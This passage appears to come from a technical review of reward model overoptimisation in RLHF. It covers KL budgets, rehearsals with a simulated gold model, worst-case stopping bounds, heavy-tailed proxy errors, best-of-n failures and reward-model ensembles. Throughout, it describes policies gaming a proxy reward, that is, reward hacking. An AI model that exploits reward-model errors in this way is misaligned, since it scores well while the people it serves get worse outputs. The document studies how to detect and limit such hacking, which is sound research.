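| 0.6B, noiseless | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, noiseless | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

These results are strong evidence against growth in proportion to M or √M. They barely distinguish √(log M) from log M, which are almost linear functions of each other over this range. With noiseless labels, paired tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies but showed no difference for the smallest.

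All of this concerns how high gold reward gets, but a budget depends on where it peaks, and the paper does not test whether that location follows log(pM). Aouad and colleagues chose n for each proxy by looking at the gold scores, which a real team does not have. Under the rule, the peak should move by log 500, or 6.2 nats, between the smallest and largest datasets. That is most of the range they searched, so their data could show whether it does. If p were 1, the peak for the largest dataset would be at 12.6 nats, far outside that range, and the recorded maximum would be the edge of the grid. For the rule to put every peak inside the grid, p would have to be below about 0.01. The fitted lines do not include p, so they can't be used to estimate it.

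The experiments also don't cover human preferences or trained policies, which remain for future work. Reinforcement learning uses some KL on changes unrelated to reward, so log(pM) may be too low a budget for trained policies even where it suits best-of-n.

The rule is most useful for adjusting a peak that a team has already located. If best-of-n peaked at 6 nats with 30,000 comparisons, the rule suggests a peak of about 8.3 nats with 300,000 of the same kind, provided p stays the same. It would probably change if the new comparisons were all about one topic.

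### Rehearsing the run with a simulated gold model

A team can estimate a budget by repeating the experiment of Gao and colleagues with its own prompts, starting policy and optimiser, treating the scores of the best available reward model as gold. This gold model labels pairs of responses from the reference policy, about as many as the real dataset contains. The team trains several smaller proxies on those labels, optimises a policy against each, and scores the checkpoints with the gold model. It can then read the peak of each run's gold curve and fit α and β. The real reward model is often larger than any of the proxies, so the team then extrapolates the trend in α and β to its size.

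This last step is possible because the constants change smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that α and β each changed by a roughly constant amount with every doubling of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, a single α worked for all sizes, so only β has to be extrapolated.

An invented example shows how sensitive the result is. Suppose a rehearsal with reinforcement learning gives α = 1 for every proxy and the first three values of β below. The peak is then at exp(2(α/β − 1)) nats.

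| Reward model parameters | β | Peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.50 | 7.4 |
| 400 million | 0.45 | 11.5 |
| 1.6 billion | 0.40 | 20 |
| 6.4 billion (extrapolated) | 0.35 | 41 |

Each equal step in β moves the peak further than the last. If β is 0.37 for the largest model, the peak is at 30 nats instead of 41, but the curve is so flat there that stopping at 41 loses only 1.3% of the best gain. Even if the trend fails and β stays at 0.40, the loss is about 8%. The extrapolated peak can therefore be wrong by many nats with little loss, as long as the formula still holds at that distance. A rehearsal can check this by fitting the curves at low KL and comparing them with the results at higher KL.

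Trends with the amount of data are harder to use. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but α and β did not follow a clean formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the data did not help. Guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought it to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 brought it to 0.655. A rehearsal should therefore match the number of distinct comparisons in the real dataset, and a team that can only run a small one risks studying proxies that have learned almost nothing. The threshold may not carry over to other models. Gao and colleagues noted that larger reward models did not need much less data to reach it, which contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings.

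They also proposed that two reward models with equal validation loss should be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their sizes and amounts of training data. If so, a team could place its real reward model on the rehearsal's trend by its loss alone. But their evidence was weak, and human labels are noisier than the gold model's, so the same loss does not mean the same quality.

### Methods without a separate reward model

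A rehearsal also works for direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods, which train the policy directly on the comparisons. DPO raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones, relative to the reference policy π₀. The log ratio log π(y) − log π₀(y) acts as an implicit reward. A penalty coefficient controls how far the policy moves.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, with seven penalty coefficients each. Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters were trained to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset. With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. The runs with the smallest penalties did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse while their KL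 kept growing. A rehearsal that scores only the finished policies would miss this peak, so it also needs to score checkpoints from early in the first pass.

In the same experiments, a quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the data may not reveal which is right. Either formula will do for a peak that lies among the measured points. The choice matters when extrapolating to a larger reward model, because the peak depends exponentially on the ratio α/β under the reinforcement learning formula but only on its square under the quadratic. A team should extrapolate with both and include the difference between the two estimates in its uncertainty.

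### Whether a smaller policy can take part

Rehearsals take much less compute with a small policy, and early evidence suggested that the resulting budget might also suit a larger one. Gao and colleagues optimised policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model and found that gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. The larger policy gained less because it started from a higher level, but the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. Results were similar with a second, larger reward model, but they tried only those two policy sizes.

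Model size did matter for the direct methods. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL under the same penalties and began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the largest model was less prone to overoptimisation. This need not contradict the earlier finding, because in DPO the policy is also its own reward model. A larger policy therefore brings a better reward model, and the improvement fits the trend with reward model size.

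A newer result, from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, is harder to reconcile. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on story preferences inferred from Reddit votes. They used its labels to train judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which are reward models that read two stories and write a verdict on which is better. The policies were trained by online DPO, in which a judge repeatedly compares fresh pairs of responses from the current policy. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before the verdict, larger policies peaked sooner. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, gold ratings peaked around training step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy and around step 320 for the 4-billion one, while the two smallest policies were still near their best when training ended around step 460.

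Those figures are in steps, so the larger policy might have covered the same KL in fewer of them. The researchers could not settle this because the surviving KL logs had been through smoothing and other processing that they could not fully reconstruct, and some values were negative. They declined to derive a KL budget from the logs. Saving the raw KL estimate with each checkpoint would help a team planning a rehearsal avoid this problem. Until someone repeats the comparison in nats, including at least one policy of the real size is safer than assuming that size makes no difference.

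The type of reward model also mattered. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories, but training against judges that gave only a verdict produced a higher gold peak in seven of eight matched settings. The verdict-only runs also lost less after the peak, an average of 60 rating points compared with 130. This is another reason not to use a reward model's validation score to place it on the trend. It also means the proxies in a rehearsal should be the same type as the real reward model and trained the same way.

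### Several rounds of training

Some teams plan to collect new labels after a first round of training, fit a new reward model and optimise again. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for k such rounds if α and β stay the same and the distances d add up:

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

For k rounds, the peak is then at k · exp(α/β − 1), so each round can cover as much distance as a single round would have on its own. Two rounds would double the gain and, because KL is the square of d, allow four times as many nats from the original policy. The researchers warned that this can only hold up to some number of rounds.

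Later experiments suggest that the formula overestimates the gains from later rounds, because it assumes that every round adds the same amount. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. Overoptimisation tended to shrink as the reward models improved over the rounds, though a little remained after the fourth. Gains diminished after three rounds for most of the methods they compared. A team that plans several rounds should rehearse several, or reset the budget after each one.

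### Scoring a stopping rule

A rehearsal can also compare stopping rules, such as using a fixed budget or halting training when several reward models start to disagree. The team applies each rule to every rehearsal run using only what a real run would provide, such as proxy scores, KL and the responses. It then uses the run's gold curve to calculate the rule's stopping regret. Any threshold in a rule should be set using different runs from those used to score the rule.

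Suppose that three proxies with best-of-n have peaks at 4, 6.25 and 9 nats. A fixed budget of 6.25 nats loses 6% of the best gain in gold reward on the first, nothing on the second and 3% on the third, or 3.0% on average. A monitor that stops the first two runs exactly at their peaks but lets the third continue to 16 nats loses 11% on the third, or 3.7% on average. The monitor stops correctly more often, but the fixed budget loses less gold reward and requires no monitoring. A more elaborate rule should at least beat a constant budget taken from the other rehearsal runs.

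Measurement noise can distort this comparison. In one run by Raychev and colleagues, the policy's gold rating jumped from 414 to 542 within ten training steps. Taking the highest single reading as the peak overstates the peak's height and therefore the regret of every rule. It may also put the peak in the wrong place. Fitting a curve through many checkpoints and repeating runs with different random seeds both help. Wolf and colleagues used eight seeds for nearly all their settings.

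### Why the estimate tends to be too high

A rehearsal detects an error in the proxy only if the gold model doesn't share it. Gao and colleagues listed correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to real settings. If both models overrate confident prose, for example, the rehearsal counts more confident prose as an improvement, while real people may judge it a loss. The rehearsal therefore underestimates β and puts the peak too late. If it gives α = 1 and β = 0.15 for best-of-n when the true β is 0.2, the budget is 11.1 nats instead of 6.25. The policy's gain is then 11% smaller than at the true peak.

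The story-writing experiments show that a gold model's ratings can be a poor measure of writing quality. In one setting, 94% of the responses from the highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line. The gold model also came from the same model family as the judges and, like the judges that did better, gave verdicts without reasoning. Raychev and colleagues used another model from that family to compare policies trained with the two kinds of judge. It chose those from the verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. Aouad and colleagues took their gold model and proxies from different families, a sensible precaution, although different families can still share errors.

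Labels that are too consistent can hide the peak. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulation of learning from human feedback, policies trained on human preferences improved and then got worse, but policies trained on preferences from a single GPT-4 annotator did not get worse. The decline reappeared when the researchers varied the simulated annotators and added random label noise, and noise alone also seemed to produce it. Consistent labels do not always hide the peak, since Gao and colleagues found clear peaks without any noise. But if a rehearsal with clean labels shows no peak, that is poor evidence that the real run has none. The team should repeat the rehearsal with labels about as noisy as its own annotators'.

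*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier work on overoptimisation relied on synthetic settings, because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to follow a training run. So nobody can say how much to reduce a rehearsed budget, but some reduction is reasonable because shared errors and overly clean labels both inflate it. Halving the number of nats sacrifices fairly little if the rehearsal was right. The fitted formulas put that loss at about 9% of the best gain for best-of-n and 5% for reinforcement learning. If the true peak was at half the rehearsed budget, halving avoids losses of about 17% and 8% respectively.

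## Stopping rules that assume a bound on the reward model's error

Rehearsals with a simulated gold model tend to give a budget that is too high. One can instead assume a limit on how wrong the reward model can be, and stop once further optimisation could do harm under some gold reward consistent with that limit. Such rules need no gold scores during training, but they usually stop too early, and their guarantees fail if the assumed limit is wrong.

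### The angle between proxy and gold reward

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) proved a rule of this kind in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* for finite decision processes, where an agent has finitely many states and actions. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's average reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. A reward function is then a direction in the space of frequencies, and the angle between the proxy's direction and the gold reward's measures how far they disagree. The calculation first removes any part of a reward that no policy can affect. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

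The possible frequencies fill a region with flat sides, because no frequency can fall below zero. An optimiser that follows the steepest increase in the proxy starts out in the proxy's direction, and gold reward rises as long as the angle between that direction and the gold reward's is below 90°. When the optimiser reaches a side of the region, it has to move along that side, and gold reward may start to fall.

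Take a single prompt with three possible responses, each of which the policy initially gives a third of the time.

| Response | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The angle here is 34°. The optimiser first shifts probability from C to A and B. When C reaches zero, the policy gives A 56% of the time and B 44%, and gold reward has risen from 0.53 to 0.78. The only way to raise proxy reward further is to replace B with A, which raises it from 0.91 to 1.0 but lowers gold reward to 0.60.

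The rule is to stop before the first step for which

(increase in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ · ‖R‖

θ is the largest angle the developer considers possible between the proxy and gold rewards, and ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy reward vector. The left side equals ‖R‖ times the cosine of the angle between the step and the proxy. The step can lower a gold reward within θ of the proxy only if that angle and θ add up to more than 90°, which is the same condition as the inequality. In the example, the proxy gains 0.75 per unit of distance before the turn and 0.14 after it. With θ = 34° the threshold is 0.42, so the rule stops at the turn.

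If the proxy gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking, as it does under steepest ascent, no other point on the path gives a higher minimum over all the gold rewards within θ than this stopping point. If the gain doesn't shrink steadily, the rule may stop at a worse point but still prevents a decline. Setting θ too small can remove the protection completely. In the example, any θ below about 11° lets the optimiser run all the way to A.

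The rule can also stop optimisation too early. Suppose A is worth 1.0 and B 0.6. The angle is now 13°, but a developer who knows only that it is at most 34° still stops at the same place. Gold reward there is 0.82, and continuing would have raised it to 1.0, so stopping there loses 38% of the available gain.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments such as grids, trees and randomly generated processes. Without the rule, gold reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The rule prevented every fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. Losses were smaller when the angle was small. They recommend the rule when avoiding a decline is essential. It is less suitable for a developer who wants the smallest stopping regret.

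It would also be hard to apply to a language model, because the angle gives every possible text the same weight, including gibberish the model would almost never write. A sample of ordinary responses is therefore not enough to estimate the angle.

### A bound based on correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a quantity that a team can measure. They assume that proxy and gold reward have a correlation of r over responses from the reference policy. Their measure of distance is the chi-squared divergence,

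χ² = Σ π(y)² / π₀(y) − 1

which is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the trained policy's responses, minus 1. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so χ² reacts much more strongly when a rare response becomes common. If a policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives 1% of the time, the KL is 4.6 nats and χ² is 99.

Their result is a lower limit on the gold reward gained:

gold gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

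Both gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy. The bound follows from rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under that policy, then writing the proxy as r times the gold reward plus a remainder. The remainder is uncorrelated with gold reward and has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, optimisation can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²)·χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from gold reward. The bound divides this excess by r because each unit of gold reward adds only r to the proxy.

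This is closely related to the angle rule. If each response is weighted by its probability under the reference policy, r is the cosine of the angle between the two rewards, √(1 − r²) is its sine, and √χ² is the distance moved. The bound is positive when the proxy gain per unit of distance exceeds the sine of the angle, which is the angle rule's test applied to the whole move from the reference policy.

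Best-of-n is a convenient example because its χ² depends only on n. The density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which also gives the KL formula, gives χ² = n²/(2n − 1) − 1 = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If proxy scores are normally distributed, the proxy gain is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws.

| n | KL (nats) | Proxy gain | χ² | Guaranteed gold gain, r = 0.7 | Guaranteed gold gain, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
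| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.42 | 3.27 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 7.26 | −0.23 | 0.66 |

The guarantee is highest at n = 4 (a budget of 0.64 nats) when r = 0.7, and at n = 9 (1.3 nats) when r = 0.9.

These budgets come from a worst-case bound and do not estimate where gold reward peaks. If gold and proxy reward are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.7, the gold gain is 0.7 times the proxy gain. It is 0.72 at n = 4 and 1.00 at n = 8, and it keeps rising without a peak. The bound still gives a budget of n = 4, because it also has to hold for every other gold reward with the same correlation, including those where the proxy's errors are concentrated among its highest scores.

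The standard of success is also lower than reaching peak gold reward. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as optimising the proxy until gold reward falls below the reference policy's level, so a policy that has lost most of its gain since the peak has still not hacked the reward. They also show that guaranteeing any improvement is difficult in general. But if the bound is positive for a policy a team has trained, and the team's value of r is right, then gold reward has improved.

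### Why the guarantee runs out after a few nats

For any policy, χ² is at least exp(KL) − 1, because the logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms. At a KL of 10 nats, χ² is therefore at least 22,000. With r = 0.7, the guarantee would be positive only if the proxy had risen by more than 106 standard deviations.

If proxy scores are normally distributed, the proxy gain is at most √(2·KL) standard deviations. As a result, no policy can have a positive guarantee beyond about 2.3 nats for r = 0.7, 3.7 nats for r = 0.9, or 6.5 nats for r = 0.99. Reinforcement learning often reaches its peak at 10 nats or more, where this bound gives no information.

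A team still needs trusted labels to estimate r, but it can collect them before training because only the reference policy's responses need labelling. With 400 labelled responses, the standard error is about 0.026 if r is 0.7. The labels have to be ratings, or enough comparisons to produce ratings, because a correlation requires a score for each response. It is best to subtract each prompt's average from both the reward model's scores and the annotators' ratings first. Otherwise r partly measures how well the two match on which prompts are easy, which is not relevant here because a policy cannot choose its prompts.

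Random noise in the labels lowers the measured correlation, r, which makes the bound more cautious. Biases that the annotators share with the reward model, such as overrating confident answers, make r too high, so the guarantee may be false.

Laidlaw and colleagues also turned the bound into a training method. They subtract λ√χ² from the proxy reward, with λ equal to √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. They compared penalties of different types and sizes in an RLHF experiment where a larger reward model supplied the gold reward. The median gold reward over five random seeds was 16.94 with the best χ² penalty and 16.81 with the best KL penalty. The reference policy scored 16.37, and the policy trained without a penalty scored 9.16.

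The difference between the two penalties is small compared with the standard deviation of the KL penalty's results, which was 0.27. The researchers also picked the best size of each penalty by its gold reward, which a real team cannot do. They report that χ² penalties tended to depend less on choosing the right size across their environments, which is more useful for such a team to know.

### Coverage and the number of samples

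Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use the size of the proxy's errors instead of a correlation. For a given prompt, ε is the root-mean-square difference between proxy and gold reward over the reference policy's responses, with both rewards between 0 and R_max. The other quantity they need is coverage, which measures how often the reference policy already writes good responses. They pick a good policy π* as a target and define

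C = average of π*(y)/π₀(y) over responses from π*

C equals 1 plus the χ² divergence of the target policy from the reference policy. If the target always gives one excellent response that the reference policy gives 1% of the time, C is 100. A lower C means good responses are easier to find.

Up to constant factors, and provided n is large enough relative to C, best-of-n falls short of the target's gold reward by at most

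R_max · C · log(R_max/ε) / n + ε√n

The first term reflects the chance of not drawing a good enough response, and it shrinks as n grows. The second comes from the proxy's errors. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as before, so the average error among selected responses is at most √n times ε. Balancing the terms gives

n ≈ (R_max · C · log(R_max/ε) / ε)^(2/3)

With R_max = 1 and C = 10, an error of 0.1 gives about 38 samples, or 2.7 nats, and an error of 0.01 gives about 277 samples, or 4.6 nats. The formula leaves out an unknown constant. If that constant is 3, both budgets rise by about 1.1 nats. C is also unknown, since it depends on how often the reference policy produces responses as good as the target's. Like the log(pM) rule, the formula is more useful for seeing how a budget should change than for setting one. Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible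 in practice to know the n at which harm begins, especially for a single prompt.

Their work also shows that a low average error does not guarantee a good result. Every method of selecting responses falls short of the target by at least ε√C/4 in some cases. With ε = 0.1 and C = 100, that shortfall is at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

For example, suppose a reward model scores 999 out of every 1,000 responses perfectly, with gold rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. The remaining response is worthless but gets the highest possible score. The mean squared error is 0.001, and the correlation with gold reward is 0.99. Best-of-n peaks at n = 31, or 2.5 nats, with an average gold reward of 0.94. At n = 700, or 5.6 nats, it is no better than a random draw, and at n = 5,000 it returns a worthless response more than 99% of the time. A test on a few hundred ordinary responses would probably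 include no worthless responses of this kind.

### Selection that does not get worse with more samples

In best-of-n, n determines both how widely the method searches and how strongly it trusts the proxy. Huang and colleagues separate the two in a method called InferenceTimePessimism, which aims to sample from

π(y) = π₀(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

where r(y) is the proxy reward, β is a setting that controls caution, and λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Responses that score below λ are never selected. Above λ, a response's weight grows in proportion to its score, so the top scorer has an advantage but doesn't automatically win.

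The method estimates λ from one batch of responses, then goes through a second batch, accepting each response with a probability proportional to its weight and returning the first one it accepts. Drawing more responses brings the result closer to the intended distribution without making the selection more aggressive, so the guaranteed level of performance does not fall as n grows. Actual performance can still fall if it starts above the guarantee. In an experiment on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while the pessimistic method did not show this decline.

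A team using this method still has to choose how far to optimise, by setting β. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no response becomes more than about ten times as likely as it was before optimisation, which limits KL to about 2.3 nats. The best β for the guarantee is proportional to ε/√C, so it depends on the same unknown quantities as the best n. The method's advantage is that drawing more samples can no longer do harm by itself.

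### When a tiny KL buys unlimited proxy reward

Heavy-tailed errors create a more basic problem for a KL budget, since they allow a very high proxy reward at almost no KL. To prove this, Kwa and colleagues take the rare responses with scores above some high value t and make them slightly less rare, so that they appear a fraction c/t of the time. Each contributes at least t to the average, so together they add about c or more. The KL cost is roughly

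(c/t) · log( (c/t) / q )

where q is the reference policy's probability of a score above t. When q shrinks slowly enough, the factor c/t outweighs the logarithm, and the cost goes to zero as t increases.

Suppose that scores follow a power law, with a probability of t⁻³ of exceeding t, and take c = 10.

| Score threshold t | Share of responses above t | KL (nats) | χ² | Proxy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
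| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100 million | 15 |

A gain of 15 is about 17 standard deviations here, and with normally distributed scores it would require a KL divergence of 150 nats. If the high scores are due to error, gold reward hardly changes, because at least 99% of the responses come from nearly the same distribution as before. The change does show up in χ², because by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the proxy gain is at most √χ² standard deviations. A limit on χ² therefore also limits the proxy gain whenever the variance is finite.

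Training will not necessarily find such policies, even though they exist. Kwa and colleagues think the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that with an ordinary KL penalty, reward and KL would more likely grow together. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL cap, under which they expect gold reward to end up near the reference policy's level. They base this on an informal toy model rather than experiments. In the model, a policy can change the quality of its responses, how often it exploits an error, and how large an error it exploits. Once it can exploit very large errors, it can raise the reward model's score more within the KL cap by giving up some quality to exploit even larger ones.

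One remedy is to squash the proxy scores into a fixed range before reinforcement learning, so that no response can have an enormous score. Squashing doesn't affect best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. Another remedy is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with a Rényi divergence, from a family of measures that can weigh large probability ratios more heavily. It proves that proxy gains are bounded at a fixed budget if the scores have sub-Weibull tails, which may be heavier than exponential but are lighter than the power law in the table.

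### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails by scoring 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, Starling 7B and a smaller one based on Pythia. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. Only Starling's scores on random tokens gave an ambiguous result. Its scores on the Llama text looked approximately normal, and the researchers gave these more weight because a chat model is a more realistic starting point than random tokens.

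They also searched directly for text that Starling would overrate. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the Llama model's log-probability for it was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the reference policy and would gain only about 0.02 in average score. That gain is very small for so much KL divergence, so this search found nothing like the construction in the proof, though the researchers caution that a stronger search might.

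Samples can't show whether the assumed bound on the reward model's error holds for large optimisation budgets. A sample of 16,000 responses contains little information about anything rarer than one in 16,000, which corresponds to 9.7 nats.

Light tails would not rule out a decline either, because errors may depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this explains the declines that Gao and colleagues observed. In their example, quality has a standard deviation of 1, and errors are normally distributed with an average of zero at every level of quality. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses within 1 of the average quality and is zero for all others. The highest scores then go to mediocre responses with large positive errors, and strong optimisation brings quality back to its average.

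Later theoretical work also considers how errors relate to quality, as well as how heavy the error tail is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where over-optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful, and prove that the tail of the error determines which form occurs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of quality and finds that the dependence between them also matters. In one of its examples, large errors tend to occur on poor responses, and a lighter error tail makes the true goal fall faster.

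### Errors that are larger on bad responses

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out what different errors do to best-of-n. Let Q(u) be the average gold reward of responses at position u in the proxy's ranking, where 0 is the bottom and 1 is the top. The gold reward of best-of-n is then

∫ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

As n grows, the weight shifts toward the top of the ranking. At n = 64, about half of it lies above the 99th percentile. Gold reward can therefore decline with n only if Q decreases somewhere, and a decrease confined to the very top matters only at large n. The table gives the results for gold rewards with a fixed maximum.

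| Proxy error | Gold reward as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, independent of quality | Rises towards the maximum |
| Laplace (exponential tails), independent of quality | Rises and levels off |
| Heavy-tailed, independent of quality | Returns to the reference policy's average |
| Normal, with a larger spread on bad responses | Can fall below the reference policy's average |

The last row shows how normal errors can do more damage than heavy-tailed ones. If bad responses get more erratic scores, the highest scores eventually go to bad responses. In one simulation where best-of-n failed this way, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

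For questions with right and wrong answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a formula for roughly where this happens. Suppose that both kinds of answer have normally distributed proxy scores. Correct answers have a higher average score (μ_c > μ_w), but wrong answers have a larger spread (σ_w > σ_c). The best-scoring wrong answer catches up with the best-scoring correct one at about

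n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

If the averages differ by 1 and the spreads by 0.3, n* is about 260, or 4.6 nats. If the spreads differ by 0.25, it is about 3,000, or 7.0 nats. An error of 0.05 in the measured difference between the spreads therefore changes the answer by 2.4 nats in this case. The formula also gives only the scale at which wrong answers catch up, not the exact n with the highest accuracy.

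Gui and colleagues looked for such failures in public data from 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt and known correct answers. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of responses by proxy score was no worse than the average. The six exceptions were all on a programming task. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and fell by 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three others, accuracy declined from the start. With one of these three, a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, it fell by 16.5 points, although the Starling model that Kwa and colleagues tested had mostly light-tailed scores.

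The shape of the score distribution is therefore a doubtful guide to where to stop. For each prompt, *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates how heavy the tail of the proxy scores is and adapts its selection accordingly, without labels. Gui and colleagues used a simple measure of tail spread to predict which combinations needed a lower n, and it did worse than chance. They could not run a controlled comparison with *Best-of-Tails*, so its more elaborate method may do better.

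Labels worked much better. Gui and colleagues used half of the labelled data to flag combinations whose top-scoring responses were worse than average and to choose a limit on n for them. On the other half, these limits raised accuracy across the six bad combinations by an average of 9.2 percentage points compared with using all 32 responses. The usual measure of a reward model, how often it ranks pairs correctly, predicted which combinations would benefit about as well.

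Checking the reward model's error on 32 responses per prompt from the reference policy covers best-of-n only up to n = 32, or 2.5 nats of KL divergence from that policy. If two reward models differ only on the top one in 10,000 responses, best-of-n gives nearly the same results with both until n is in the thousands. A policy at 20 nats can concentrate on responses too rare to appear in any practical sample from the reference policy, so measuring the reward model's error at that distance requires labelling responses from the trained policy.

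## Using disagreement between reward models

A team can score its policy's responses with several reward models instead of one, without collecting new labels. If the models agree about responses like those in their training data and disagree about unfamiliar ones, growing disagreement would show that the policy has moved beyond what the data support. The team can apply this check at any distance from the reference policy because it uses the trained policy's own responses. However, the reward models can all make the same mistake, which this check would miss.

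### The stopping curve

The team trains k reward models for the same task, often five. They can differ in their random seeds, in the comparisons they learn from, or in the pretrained language model they start from. During optimisation the team saves checkpoints, samples responses from each one to a fixed set of prompts, and scores the responses with all k models. For each checkpoint it computes

S = mean score − λ · standard deviation

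The standard deviation measures how much the models disagree, and λ sets how heavily that disagreement counts. The team plots S against KL and stops at the checkpoint where S peaks.

Reward models' scores need a common scale before they can be compared. Training depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so each model's scores can include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this makes the minimum or median across models meaningless. They trained their models with a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero. For existing models, a team can subtract each model's average score for the reference policy's responses to the same prompt, then divide by the standard deviation of the model's scores on reference responses.

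The team can calculate the disagreement at a checkpoint in two ways. It can take the standard deviation of the k models' scores for each response and average the results, or average each model's scores first and take the standard deviation of the k averages. Suppose one model scores two responses 1 and 3, and another scores them 3 and 1. Their scores differ on both responses, but both models' averages are 2. The second calculation is better for setting a KL budget, because the budget concerns a checkpoint's average quality and the first calculation also counts errors that cancel out across responses.

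The KL at which S peaks depends strongly on λ. As an invented example, suppose the mean score rises as 1.2d, where d is √KL as before, and the standard deviation rises as 0.1d². Then S = 1.2d − 0.1λd², which peaks at d = 6/λ, or a KL of 36/λ² nats.

| λ | KL budget (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36 |
| 1.2 | 25 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 2.4 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 4 |

Doubling λ divides the budget by four. The two reward models described earlier had the same proxy curve, 1.2d, but their gold rewards peaked at 6.25 and 25 nats. If their disagreement curves were also the same, the right λ would be 2.4 for the first and 1.2 for the second, and the team could not tell from the scores which value suited which model. The team has to calibrate λ against gold reward, which requires the trusted score it lacks. A rehearsal with a simulated gold model can supply a value for λ, but that value is subject to the rehearsal's errors.

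A standard deviation taken from only five models is also imprecise. With normally distributed errors, its standard error is about a third of its value. At λ = 2, a measured spread a third too low raises the budget in the example from 9 to 20 nats, and one a third too high lowers it to 5. Sampling more responses does not help, because the same five models score every checkpoint.

### Optimising the combined score

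Most research on ensembles uses the combined score as the optimiser's reward, not to decide when to stop. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested three such rewards: the mean of five models' scores, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. The researchers repeated the experiment of Gao and colleagues with open models. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences served as the gold standard, the policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and most of the reward models had 44 million. The five models in an ensemble learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. In half of the experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels because human annotators disagree at about that rate.

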